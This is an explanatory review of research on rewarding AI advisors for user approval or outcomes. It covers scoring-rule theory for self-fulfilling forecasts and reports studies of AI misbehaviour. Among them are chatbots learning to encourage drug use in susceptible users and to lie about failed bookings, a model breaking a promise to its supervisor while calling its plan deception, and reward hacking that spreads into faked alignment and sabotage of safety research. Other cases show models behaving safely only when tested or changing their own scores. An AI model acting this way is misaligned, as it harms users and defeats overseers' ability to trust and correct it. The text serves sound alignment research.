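Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the most severe results so far in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A language model played each user and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and repeated the process with the new version.

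They built four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations between them.

| Setting | Answers per conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | 2 | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | 2 | Answers that came after a risky act they had enjoyed | To make the act sound safer |
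| Politics | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called this a clever plan and told her how to avoid being noticed. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

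Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so the researchers divided the simulated patients into a susceptible group, who rated it highly, and a larger group who preferred sound advice. The chatbot also saw notes about each patient, which suggested that susceptible patients were gullible or too dependent on the therapist and that the others made independent decisions.

Even when only 2% of patients were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in that group and to give the others proper advice. In one comparison, the researchers gave it two sets of notes on the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was exhausted at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the therapist, the chatbot told him to take a small dose. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him about relapsing and offered to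 help him get through the week.

A small susceptible group is enough because the chatbot can tell its members from other patients. If it gave everyone the same answer, encouraging drug use would lose far more ratings than it gained. Once it can adapt to each patient, it can give harmful answers to the susceptible few without losing ratings from the rest. It didn't need notes about gullibility to do this. When the only difference in the notes was that susceptible patients liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the original notes. When the opening messages and notes were the same for both groups, it had to identify susceptible patients during the conversation, and it gave harmful answers to 75% of them and 20% of the others.

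### When a rating rewards what the client does next

In the therapy setting, the chatbot pleased people by approving of what they already wanted to do. The action-advice setting differed because its users hadn't made up their minds. They asked about things like smoking, gambling, overspending or skipping medication. One was stressed at work and had heard from a colleague that online bingo was a good way to unwind, but worried that it might lead to a gambling problem.

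The chatbot answered, and the simulated user rated the answer. Another model call then estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and a random draw with roughly that probability decided whether she did. If she did, the simulation gave her a good experience. She then continued the conversation and rated a second answer. The conversation's training score was the average of her ratings, so the second rating also counted toward the first answer's score.

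Suppose a user rates a cautious first answer 7, stays away from bingo, and rates the next answer 6, for an average of 6.5. If the first answer is encouraging instead, she rates it only 6, but she goes, enjoys herself, and rates the next answer 9, for an average of 7.5. Training then strengthens the encouragement, even though she liked the cautious answer better when she read it.

The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of the risky act and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. No one had told it to promote gambling or smoking, and no one measured either as a goal. The reward came entirely from users' ratings, but one way to raise those ratings ran through an event outside the conversation:

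$$\text{first answer} \to \text{client's action} \to \text{client's experience} \to \text{later rating} \to \text{reward}$$

Extending the horizon of the approval signal to just two answers therefore rewarded changing the world, a problem usually attributed to outcome feedback. MONA would remove this incentive, but not the ones in the therapy and politics settings, where one answer was enough to create them.

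Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic, since harmful acts don't reliably make people rate a chatbot more highly. It is more realistic for harms that take time to appear. Someone whose advisor encourages them to gamble may enjoy the first week and rate the advisor highly at the end of it, but might give a low rating a year later. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction could discourage or reinforce such advice, depending on whether clients discover the harm before they give the rating.

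The experiment also provides little evidence about how the problem grows with longer horizons. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm over conversations of one or two steps, but training was unstable at that length. They think better methods would make long-term manipulation more effective.

### Filtering and safety training

The researchers tried to prevent the damage in two ways, first by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when such examples made up three quarters of the data, but improved its scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem. Even without the safety examples, the tests often failed to detect the change, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of patients scored about the same as the original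 model.

They then filtered the training data by using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful. This often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. For therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

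Filtering produced a subtler problem in the booking setting. Without filtering, the chatbot told users that a failed booking had gone through. Filtering largely stopped the lying, but the chatbot instead steered people away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had access to the failed booking, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but a question about the weather looks like ordinary concern unless someone asks why the chatbot raised it then. Users would also find the steering harder to detect, because a false confirmation would be exposed at the airport, while someone who decided to stay at home might never suspect anything.

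### What simulated users can show

Experiments with simulated users can show that a kind of feedback is enough to teach a model a behaviour. Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model and used a simple training method that explores only by chance, yet the model still learned the harmful strategies. Few researchers would want to test this on real people with addictions, because the chatbot might encourage their addiction.

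Simulations can't show how many real clients would reward such answers or how strongly. The researchers wrote prompts that made some simulated users reward harm, so the existence of such users is an assumption. The 2% result makes the assumption easier to accept, because it requires only a few such people among the millions who use a popular chatbot. But rare clients would also give few ratings, and real ratings are noisier and much less frequent than a simulated user's.

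Results from people support parts of this account. Wen and colleagues' judges accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training, and ChatGPT's users liked the sycophantic update in the trial. When El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, people chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. This suggests that the simulation predicted persuasiveness well, though the test didn't measure whether people chose the pitches because of their false claims. None of these studies shows real clients teaching an advisor to single out vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the only platforms known to train on user feedback, which is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause.

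### Goals or habits

Targeting gullible patients looks like the behaviour of an advisor that wants high ratings and has figured out how to get them, but a set of habits could produce the same behaviour. The chatbot might have learned to encourage patients whose notes mention dependence and to be careful with the rest, without representing ratings at all. The colour experiment fits this explanation well, because "encourage people who like red" is a very simple habit.

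Some of the behaviour spread. The chatbot trained only on action advice also lied about failed bookings, which it had never had a chance to practise. A narrow habit of playing down the risks of smoking wouldn't explain that, but either a wish for high ratings or a broader habit of leaving out bad news would. Users rewarded the behaviour in both settings, so the test doesn't show what the chatbot would do if honesty earned the higher rating.

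The researchers also asked the therapy chatbot to write out its motives before answering. With susceptible patients, it nearly always claimed to be acting for their benefit, sometimes while planning to deceive them. With the man who was off methamphetamine, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. This is the closest these experiments come to a stated aim of keeping a client's approval. However, the instructions pressed the chatbot to keep looking for deeper motives until it reached a root one, and training had never rewarded it for describing its motives accurately. Williams and colleagues suspect that it was justifying behaviour it had already learned.

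## Whether rewarding results gives an advisor a stake in events

Even if a reward based on results ignores the client's opinion of the advice, it can give the advisor a reason to influence what happens to her. That reason depends on what the developer measures. An advisor rewarded for profit gains when measured profit rises, while one rewarded for accurate forecasts gains when events become easier to predict, whether or not those events are good for anyone. Most of the theory is about forecasts, which are the simplest kind of advice to score.

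### When honesty scores best

A scoring rule assigns a forecast a number based on the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best possible expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Squared error (also called the Brier loss) and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper.

This guarantee assumes that nobody involved can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that an early paper on scoring rules, from 1956, states this assumption outright. It holds for the weather but less well for inflation, since people who expect higher prices may buy early and push prices up. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called a performative prediction.

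Suppose an advisor publishes the probability $p$ that a new shopping street will be full by the end of the year. Shopkeepers read the forecast and are more willing to sign a lease there if it is high, so the true probability becomes $q = 0.3 + 0.6p$. The advisor's expected Brier loss is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q) = 0.3 - 0.2p^2$$

The first term on the left is the advisor's error. The second measures how hard the event is to predict, and it is no longer fixed because the report changes $q$.

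| Report | True probability after the report | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.0036 | 0.1344 | 0.1380 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

Only a report of 0.75 is still accurate once people have heard it. But the advisor scores best by reporting 1, which is false and raises the event's probability to 0.9. The error lowers its expected score by 0.01, but making the event more predictable raises the score by almost ten times as much.

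The incentive is much weaker if shopkeepers respond less to the report. With $q = 0.6 + 0.2p$, the honest report is still 0.75, but the best-scoring report is about 0.83 and lowers the expected loss by only 0.004.

The arithmetic is the same when the predicted event is a disaster rather than a full shopping street. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money based partly on the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each produce exactly the probability they state. Under the Brier loss, 10% and 90% score equally well, so an advisor restricted to honest reports would have no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run unlikely. Without that restriction, it would score best by reporting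 that a run is certain, which would make the actual probability about 95%.

### Looking for a better rule

The shopping street is an example of what Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls drift, where the true probability moves towards the forecast. Chan also considers the reverse, where a confident forecast makes the event less certain. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay at home if they hear she is bound to win. Suppose she would have a 90% chance without this effect. In Chan's model, the report with the lowest Brier loss is about 70%, which leaves her with an 84% chance.

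Chan proves that in both models no strictly proper rule makes the honest report the best one, except when the probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Fining the forecaster for misreporting helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the chance of failing an audit is the square of the distance between the report and 0.75. In the shopping street example, a fine of 1.7 lowers the best report from 1 to 0.85 and a fine of 15.2 lowers it to 0.76, but no finite fine lowers it to 0.75.

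A flat payment combined with audits works, because the forecaster has nothing to gain from the event and its only incentive is to avoid the fine. Chan is unsure how to fine an algorithm. A developer could subtract something from its reward, but an auditor would still have to know the honest forecast, and someone who already knew it would have little need for the advisor.

Oesterheld and colleagues allow almost any relationship between the forecast and the event. They call a report a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster, having made it, believes will happen. Under fairly mild assumptions, they show that the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

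For events with two outcomes, a special rule can make the error as small as the developer likes. Every proper rule corresponds to a convex function $G$, where $G(p)$ is the score an honest forecaster expects when the probability is $p$, with higher scores now being better. If a report of $p$ makes the true probability $f(p)$, its expected score is $G(p) + G'(p)(f(p)-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best report, if it is not at 0 or 1, satisfies

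$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

The left side is the error. On the right, $f'(p)$ is how strongly the event responds to the forecast, and the fraction depends only on the scoring rule. With $G(p) = e^{kp}$, the fraction is $1/k$, so a large $k$ makes the error small. In the shopping street example, $k = 60$ gives a best report of 0.775 and a true probability of 0.765.

However, this rule penalizes some mistakes far more than others. With $k = 60$, the penalty for a mistake about an event with a probability of two thirds is about 22,000 times the penalty for the same mistake about an event with a probability of one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one case and a few cents in the other. A model trained this way might forecast badly wherever the penalties were small. The researchers prove that every rule with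 this kind of guarantee has the same problem, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks. The rule would also leave the bank in trouble, because it gives the 90% forecast the highest score of the three self-fulfilling forecasts.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case. The possible reports can be pictured as points on a map, where the height of each point is the score an honest forecaster would expect if those were the true probabilities. With two outcomes the map is only a line, so a forecaster who wants to move the true probabilities uphill has to misreport along that line, and the rule can make the penalty large compared with the gain. With three outcomes, the forecaster can misreport sideways, along a contour, for a very small penalty. If people respond to the sideways error in a way that moves the true probabilities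 uphill, the forecaster gains more than it loses. Making the map steeper doesn't help, because it increases the gain as well as the penalty.

The proof uses a client reaction chosen to produce an error, but errors are also common without one. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes and scored the forecasts by squared error. The distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. This is large enough to mislead a client, though the cases were simple and nobody knows how closely real clients' reactions resemble the simulated ones.

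### Forecasts that decide what someone does

A forecast often affects events only through the action someone takes after hearing it. In that case the advisor can give a separate forecast for each possible action. Boeken and colleagues give the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever an advisor predicts many Covid cases. If distancing always works, any single forecast is wrong, because officials prevent the cases if the advisor predicts many and let them happen if the advisor predicts few. But the advisor can correctly forecast many cases without distancing and few with it.

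Separate forecasts create another problem, because only the forecast for the chosen action is tested. Chen, Kash and colleagues note in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that this can make some actions worth more to the forecaster than others. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm showed how a forecaster could exploit this. Suppose a shopkeeper is choosing between two sites for a branch. The high street has a 50% chance of success and the retail park has 25%. If the advisor reports both honestly, she chooses the high street, and the advisor's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the advisor says that the high street has only a 20% chance, she chooses the retail park. The false forecast is then never tested, and the advisor's expected loss on its accurate forecast for the retail park is only 0.1875.

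Othman and Sandholm proved that if the client always takes the action with the best forecast, this problem affects every symmetric rule, meaning one that doesn't depend on which outcomes she prefers. Boeken and colleagues proved more generally that ordinary scoring rules can reward false forecasts, even for the action that someone takes, if the rule's designer knows nothing about how forecasts lead to actions.

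One remedy is to choose partly at random. The client gives each action $a$ some probability $\phi(a)$ of being chosen, then divides the advisor's score by that probability. If $S(p_a, q_a)$ is the expected score for forecasting $p_a$ when the truth is $q_a$, the advisor's total expected score is

$$\sum_a \phi(a)\,\frac{S(p_a,q_a)}{\phi(a)} = \sum_a S(p_a,q_a)$$

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor gains nothing by steering the client. With Brier losses, the advisor's expected loss is 0.4375 if it is honest about both sites and 0.5275 if it lies about the high street.

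However, the client must sometimes do what she thinks is a mistake. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) observe in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that strict honesty about every action requires each one to have some chance of being chosen. If the shopkeeper takes the worse site 1% of the time, she must multiply the advisor's score by 100 when she does. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that training on very small probabilities requires very large amounts of data.

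Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the reward for predictability directly. If an evaluator sees several outcomes of the same action, she can estimate how much of the loss comes from unpredictability and subtract it. The advisor then gains nothing from choosing an event that is easier to predict. This could work for a chatbot that gives the same forecast to thousands of similar clients, but not for a shopkeeper who will open one branch and see only one outcome.

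### Giving the advisor a share

A client could also share part of her gains with the advisor. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, for a client who always follows the recommendation. They show that a rule rewards honest recommendations and predictions only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project.

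In their simplest example, adapted to a single decision with a positive expected gain, the expert predicts a gain of $m$ and receives

$$m\,y - \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

where $y$ is the actual gain. This is like buying $m$ shares at a price that rises with each share. Suppose the high street has an expected gain of 4 and the retail park 2. Recommending the high street and predicting 4 earns the expert 8 on average. Recommending the retail park honestly earns 2, and overstating its gain as 4 earns nothing. Predicting a gain of 6 from the high street earns only 6. The expert therefore does best by recommending the better site and stating its expected gain correctly.

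Such a rule can strictly reward the expert for accuracy about only one feature of the outcome, the expected gain. If the shopkeeper also rewarded accuracy about, say, the risk of bankruptcy, the expert would have a reason to recommend a more predictable plan. For example, if the best plan has four equally likely outcomes, an honest expert expects a score of 0.25 for recommending it under a standard version of the Brier score, but 1 for recommending a plan that is certain to fail.

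Boeken and colleagues found a way to relax this limit if the client knows that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than some amount. She can add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action attractive. This works best when one choice is clearly better, but she also has the least need for detailed probabilities then.

A share in the gain gives the advisor the right stake only if the measured gain is what the client cares about. An AI advisor with a share in the shopkeeper's profits would still recommend the vending machines. The expert in the theorem can only recommend and predict, but an AI advisor that also kept the shopkeeper's accounts could profit by falsifying them. Hudson notes that clients find it hard to specify their utility, and that the scheme can fail if the outcome changes what they want or their ability to report it honestly.

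Instead of writing down her preferences, the shopkeeper could say afterwards how well things went. But the advisor would then benefit from lowering her standards, the same problem as with hindsight ratings.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider several experts advising on the same decision. They show that if any expert's information could change the choice, none of the experts can be allowed to profit when the project fails. This rules out letting experts bet against the project, as traders can in an ordinary market.

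Some advisors already have a stake in events. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a hired banquet hall if rain is likely. Her weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose she hires the hall if the forecast is above 50%, the true chance of rain is 40%, and the forecaster gains 0.2 from the booking. He will lie and report just over 50%, because this raises his expected Brier loss by only 0.01.

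Boutilier proposes that the mayor adjust the forecaster's pay so that his pay and his private gain together form a proper score. Here she would deduct 0.2 whenever she hired the hall. If she mistakenly deducted only 0.15, he would still gain 0.05 when she hired it, and would lie whenever the honest forecast was less than about 22 percentage points below the threshold. Boutilier proves general limits on how much such mistakes can distort a forecast and the decision based on it. Applying these limits requires some idea of what the expert wants, but a developer may not know what a trained model tends to bring about, or even whether it favours one outcome over another.

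### Competing forecasters

In Hudson's method, at least two advisors make forecasts for each action, and each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If one advisor steers the client towards something easy to predict, forecasting becomes easier for its rivals too, so the steering doesn't raise its score. The method needs neither random choices nor a measure of the client's gain.

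Suppose the shopkeeper asks two advisors about the sites and, for each site, believes the more favourable forecast. If both say that the high street has a 20% chance, she chooses the retail park and both score zero. But if one told the truth, she would choose the high street. The honest advisor's expected loss would then be 0.25 and the liar's 0.34, so the honest advisor would score 0.09 and the liar −0.09. Each therefore has a reason to break an agreement to lie. Hudson proves that whenever each advisor is doing the best it can given what the others report, the client chooses the right action and every forecast for that action is honest.

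Among symmetric rules, only those where one advisor's gain is another's loss can guarantee this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest forecasts are very unlikely to arise by accident. The main proof assumes that all the advisors know the same true probabilities, which is more plausible for two copies of one model than for models from different companies. The rules also give advisors only a weak reason to be honest about actions nobody takes.

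Hudson tested the method on small models in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models forecast the chosen action's outcome very accurately because they had learned to influence the choice. Their average accuracy over all actions rose at first but then fell sharply, and the simulated client stopped gaining from their advice. With competition, accuracy and the client's gains kept rising.

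Training explicitly calculated how each forecast would affect the client's decision, which gave these models an unusually direct route to manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that competition can counteract a strong incentive to manipulate, but it provides little evidence about how readily an ordinary chatbot would learn to steer people.

### Past events and live events

All these incentives arise only if the forecast can affect the outcome it is scored on. A model trained on last year's events can't change them, so a strictly proper scoring rule rewards it for honesty. Most of the forecasting systems trained on outcomes were trained on past events. FutureWorld used live events, but it had no clients acting on its forecasts.

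Hudson's second experiment supports this reply. It began with models that had already learned to manipulate the client, then left out of the training calculation the effect of their forecasts on the decision, as though they were learning from historical data. The manipulation decreased, and it did so faster and further when training made two different forecasts from the same model compete.

Live feedback restores the incentive, but the incentive's strength depends on how training uses the outcome. The simplest method moves each new forecast closer to the last outcome, treating that outcome as given. Suppose the shopping street advisor starts with a forecast of 0.5. This makes the probability 0.6, so training moves the forecast towards 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 raises the probability to 0.66, and this continues until both reach 0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of training tends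 to settle on honest fixed points if the forecast's influence isn't too strong.

Reinforcement learning usually works differently, because it also strengthens reports that score better by changing the event. In the shopping street example, a report of 0.8 has a lower expected loss than 0.75, and 0.9 a lower one still, so training pushes the advisor's report up to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement-learning methods, can favour the best-scoring report in this way. Developers generally use these methods to train language models on outcomes.

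The incentive to influence events also depends on whether each draft gets its own outcome. Suppose a model drafts 16 forecasts of one event, and the developer publishes one and scores all 16 on what happens. If the published forecast makes the event more predictable, all the drafts benefit, so comparing each draft's score with the group average removes most of the incentive, much as in Hudson's competition. If 16 clients each receive a different draft, and each draft's score depends on its own client's result, the incentive remains in full. Polezhaev and colleagues likewise gave each piece of advice its own outcome when they trained their advisor for AI agents. They wanted the advice to change the result, and a developer training a human's advisor on results would want the same. But the training would also reward changing the result in ways the client would object to. MONA avoids this by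 keeping later results out of the reward.

Selection can also reward influence without live training. Suppose a company tries two finished forecasters on the shopping street and keeps the one with the better record. The honest one has an average loss of 0.1875 and the one that always reports 1 has a loss of 0.10, so the company keeps the second. Hudson lists this kind of selection, including competition between businesses, among the ways manipulative forecasting could arise. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a similar risk if developers automatically search for the training settings that produce the best live scores.

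### What the advisor learns

Training only on the past doesn't guarantee an honest forecaster either. A model might learn to report what it expects to happen, or to choose whichever report it expects to score best. Both approaches produce the same forecasts of past events, so they score equally well in training. They differ only once the model realises that people will act on what it says. Hudson lists this as a possible route to manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a more hopeful possibility, in which the model matches its forecast to its beliefs without comparing the effects of different reports. It would then settle on a fixed point, but if there were several, as in the bank example, nothing would ensure that it chose a good one.

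Live training that rewards influence might also fail to produce an advisor that seeks it. The model may never try a false report, and chance variation in outcomes could easily hide a benefit as small as 0.004. Even an advisor that learned to report 1 for the shopping street might have learned only to exaggerate. That habit would score badly in an election where overconfidence keeps supporters at home, whereas an advisor that chose reports for their effect on its score would understate the favourite's chances.

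## What tests of trained models reveal about their goals

Researchers can distinguish an advisor that has learned to exaggerate from one that chooses its reports to get a high score only by finding or creating a situation where the two would behave differently. Several groups have recently tried this with models trained on results.

### Mathematics, code and advice

Most training on results uses mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

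*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open family of language models, describes training on a fairly broad mix of about 105,000 prompts. Of these, 51% were mathematics or code, and 29% set constraints that a program could check. The other 20% were general chat, where a second model scored each answer from 0 to 1, so the reward there was closer to approval feedback.

These tasks differ from advice because nobody acts on the answers. A model solving an exercise has no client to steer and no event to make more predictable, so it can influence only its answer and how that answer is checked. Tests of such models can therefore show whether training on results makes a model attend to how it is scored, but they provide little evidence about whether a shopkeeper's advisor would start steering her business.

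The training does matter more directly to advice, because the chatbot that learns to write programs is usually the same one that people ask about their careers. A habit it learns from programming could turn up in its career advice.

Training on results seems to encourage cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had learned mainly through reinforcement learning, exploited loopholes substantially more often. But how often a model cheats doesn't reveal its goal, because it can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering what its grader wants.

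### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. If the model is trying to suit the grader, its behaviour should change too.

Telling a model in a prompt what the grader likes is a poor way to test its goals, because capable models distrust such claims. When the grader's stated preferences conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Another model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that, so it looked loyal to users while doing what it thought would score best.

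The researchers trained models on invented news articles, academic papers, company memos and other documents, all written as though a claim about the grader were true. They generated about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what graders reward but never showed an AI acting on that information, because the model might then have simply copied the behaviour.

Changing one belief isn't enough either, because the model may infer others from it. Suppose a model reads that its grader likes double quotation marks in code, which don't affect how the program runs. If it starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Similarly, in early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

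The solution was to train two copies of the model on opposite stories. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_{\text{double}}, U_{\text{single}}) - R(G_{\text{single}}, U_{\text{double}})$$

where $R$ is the share of programs in which a copy uses double quotation marks, and $G$ and $U$ are the preferences it attributes to the grader and to users. If the first copy used them in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero.

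### The gap during a training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained only capabilities, with no safety training, so these were not the versions the public used. The researchers tested three coding-style choices and set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks.

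On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the researchers set against the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from the documents, all the gaps should have grown. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

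The researchers also tested honesty, because quotation marks are harmless. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the model had learned from the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
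| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In one response, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded a broken commitment as a serious failure, then reasoned that the grader would run only the tests. It described its plan as deception and carried it out. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

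The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks therefore changed its behavior very little, perhaps because earlier training had already taught it that finishing tasks is rewarded. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest, even though it also learned that its developer's leadership wanted the opposite.

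This complicates the case for outcome feedback, which is appealing partly because the client's opinion of the advice no longer affects the reward. In this run, the model gave more attention to whatever does the scoring as it got more training of a kind that mostly rewards results. An advisor rewarded for a shop's yearly profit might similarly learn a lot about how the accountant calculates profit. However, the researchers had no matching run that rewarded approval, so the result doesn't show that outcome feedback has this effect more than ratings do.

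### Checking the method

To test whether the method could identify a known goal, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it rated the version trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. The original model had already leaned towards the grader, and the training to please users had the weakest effect of the three.

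They also tested two models that had learned to cheat when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks with exploitable checks. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats these models used. A narrow habit of cheating wouldn't explain why a model also changed its coding style to suit the grader.

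The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. A failure to find a gap is hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably.

That last problem affects the one attempt to repeat the work on a different model's training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have made the model attend to graders, since the training was probably much smaller than o3's and included fewer purely checkable tasks than a run aimed at capabilities might. Or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough to affect its behaviour.

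Other companies' models also show signs of attention to graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its training environment, and this could affect what it did. However, a model might notice a grader and still do what the user wanted.

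Less cheating does not necessarily mean less reward-seeking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good for users, but a reward-seeker would also stop cheating if better checks kept it from earning reward that way.

### When cheating spreads

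A model that learns to cheat may also learn something broader about how to behave. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested this with programming tasks from the company's own training. They gave a model general knowledge of how to cheat on such tasks, through either invented documents or its instructions, and then trained it on tasks where cheating earned full reward.

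The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in situations that had little to do with passing tests, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage research on AI safety.

Ordinary safety training, which used chat-like prompts, made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. A developer who had tested it only in conversation might have concluded that the problem was solved. This is a problem for AI advisors because they increasingly do both. The shopkeeper's advisor might answer her questions well but misbehave when it handles her accounts.

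Preventing the cheating reduced its spread to wider misbehaviour, as did using a greater variety of situations in safety training. A third measure was inoculation prompting, in which the instructions said that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. One explanation is that cheating teaches a model to be the kind of system that does forbidden things only when the cheating is itself forbidden. If so, what a model learns in training depends partly on how it interprets its own behaviour, and not just on which behaviour earns reward.

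An advisor that earns high ratings by flattering clients, despite instructions to be honest, might likewise learn a more general lesson about deception. This is speculation, because the experiment used programming tasks, and a model may not treat flattery as rule-breaking the way it treats cheating on a test.

Inoculation also has limits. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour and common remedies could hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggered it.

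Attempts to reproduce the spread in open models, including Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, had mixed results. Several models learned to cheat, but the rise in other misbehaviour was usually small, varied between runs and came mostly from one or two of the tests. In two models, the invented documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. These attempts offered only three ways to cheat, while a company's real training tasks probably contain many more. A model might memorise three tricks without forming any broader tendency.

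### Environments with built-in flaws

The model in the Anthropic experiment was taught about cheating in advance. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether models will discover loopholes that nobody has pointed out. The researchers built four training environments, each with a different loophole.

| Flaw in the environment | What models could learn |
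|---|---|
| Some situations look like tests | To behave safely only in those situations |
| An automatic measure stands in for quality | To copy text that raises the measure |
| The model reports on its own answers | To claim too often that they are correct |
| The model can reach its recorded score | To change the score |

Models often learned to exploit the flaws, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. In those cases, a developer who watched only performance would have seen nothing wrong.

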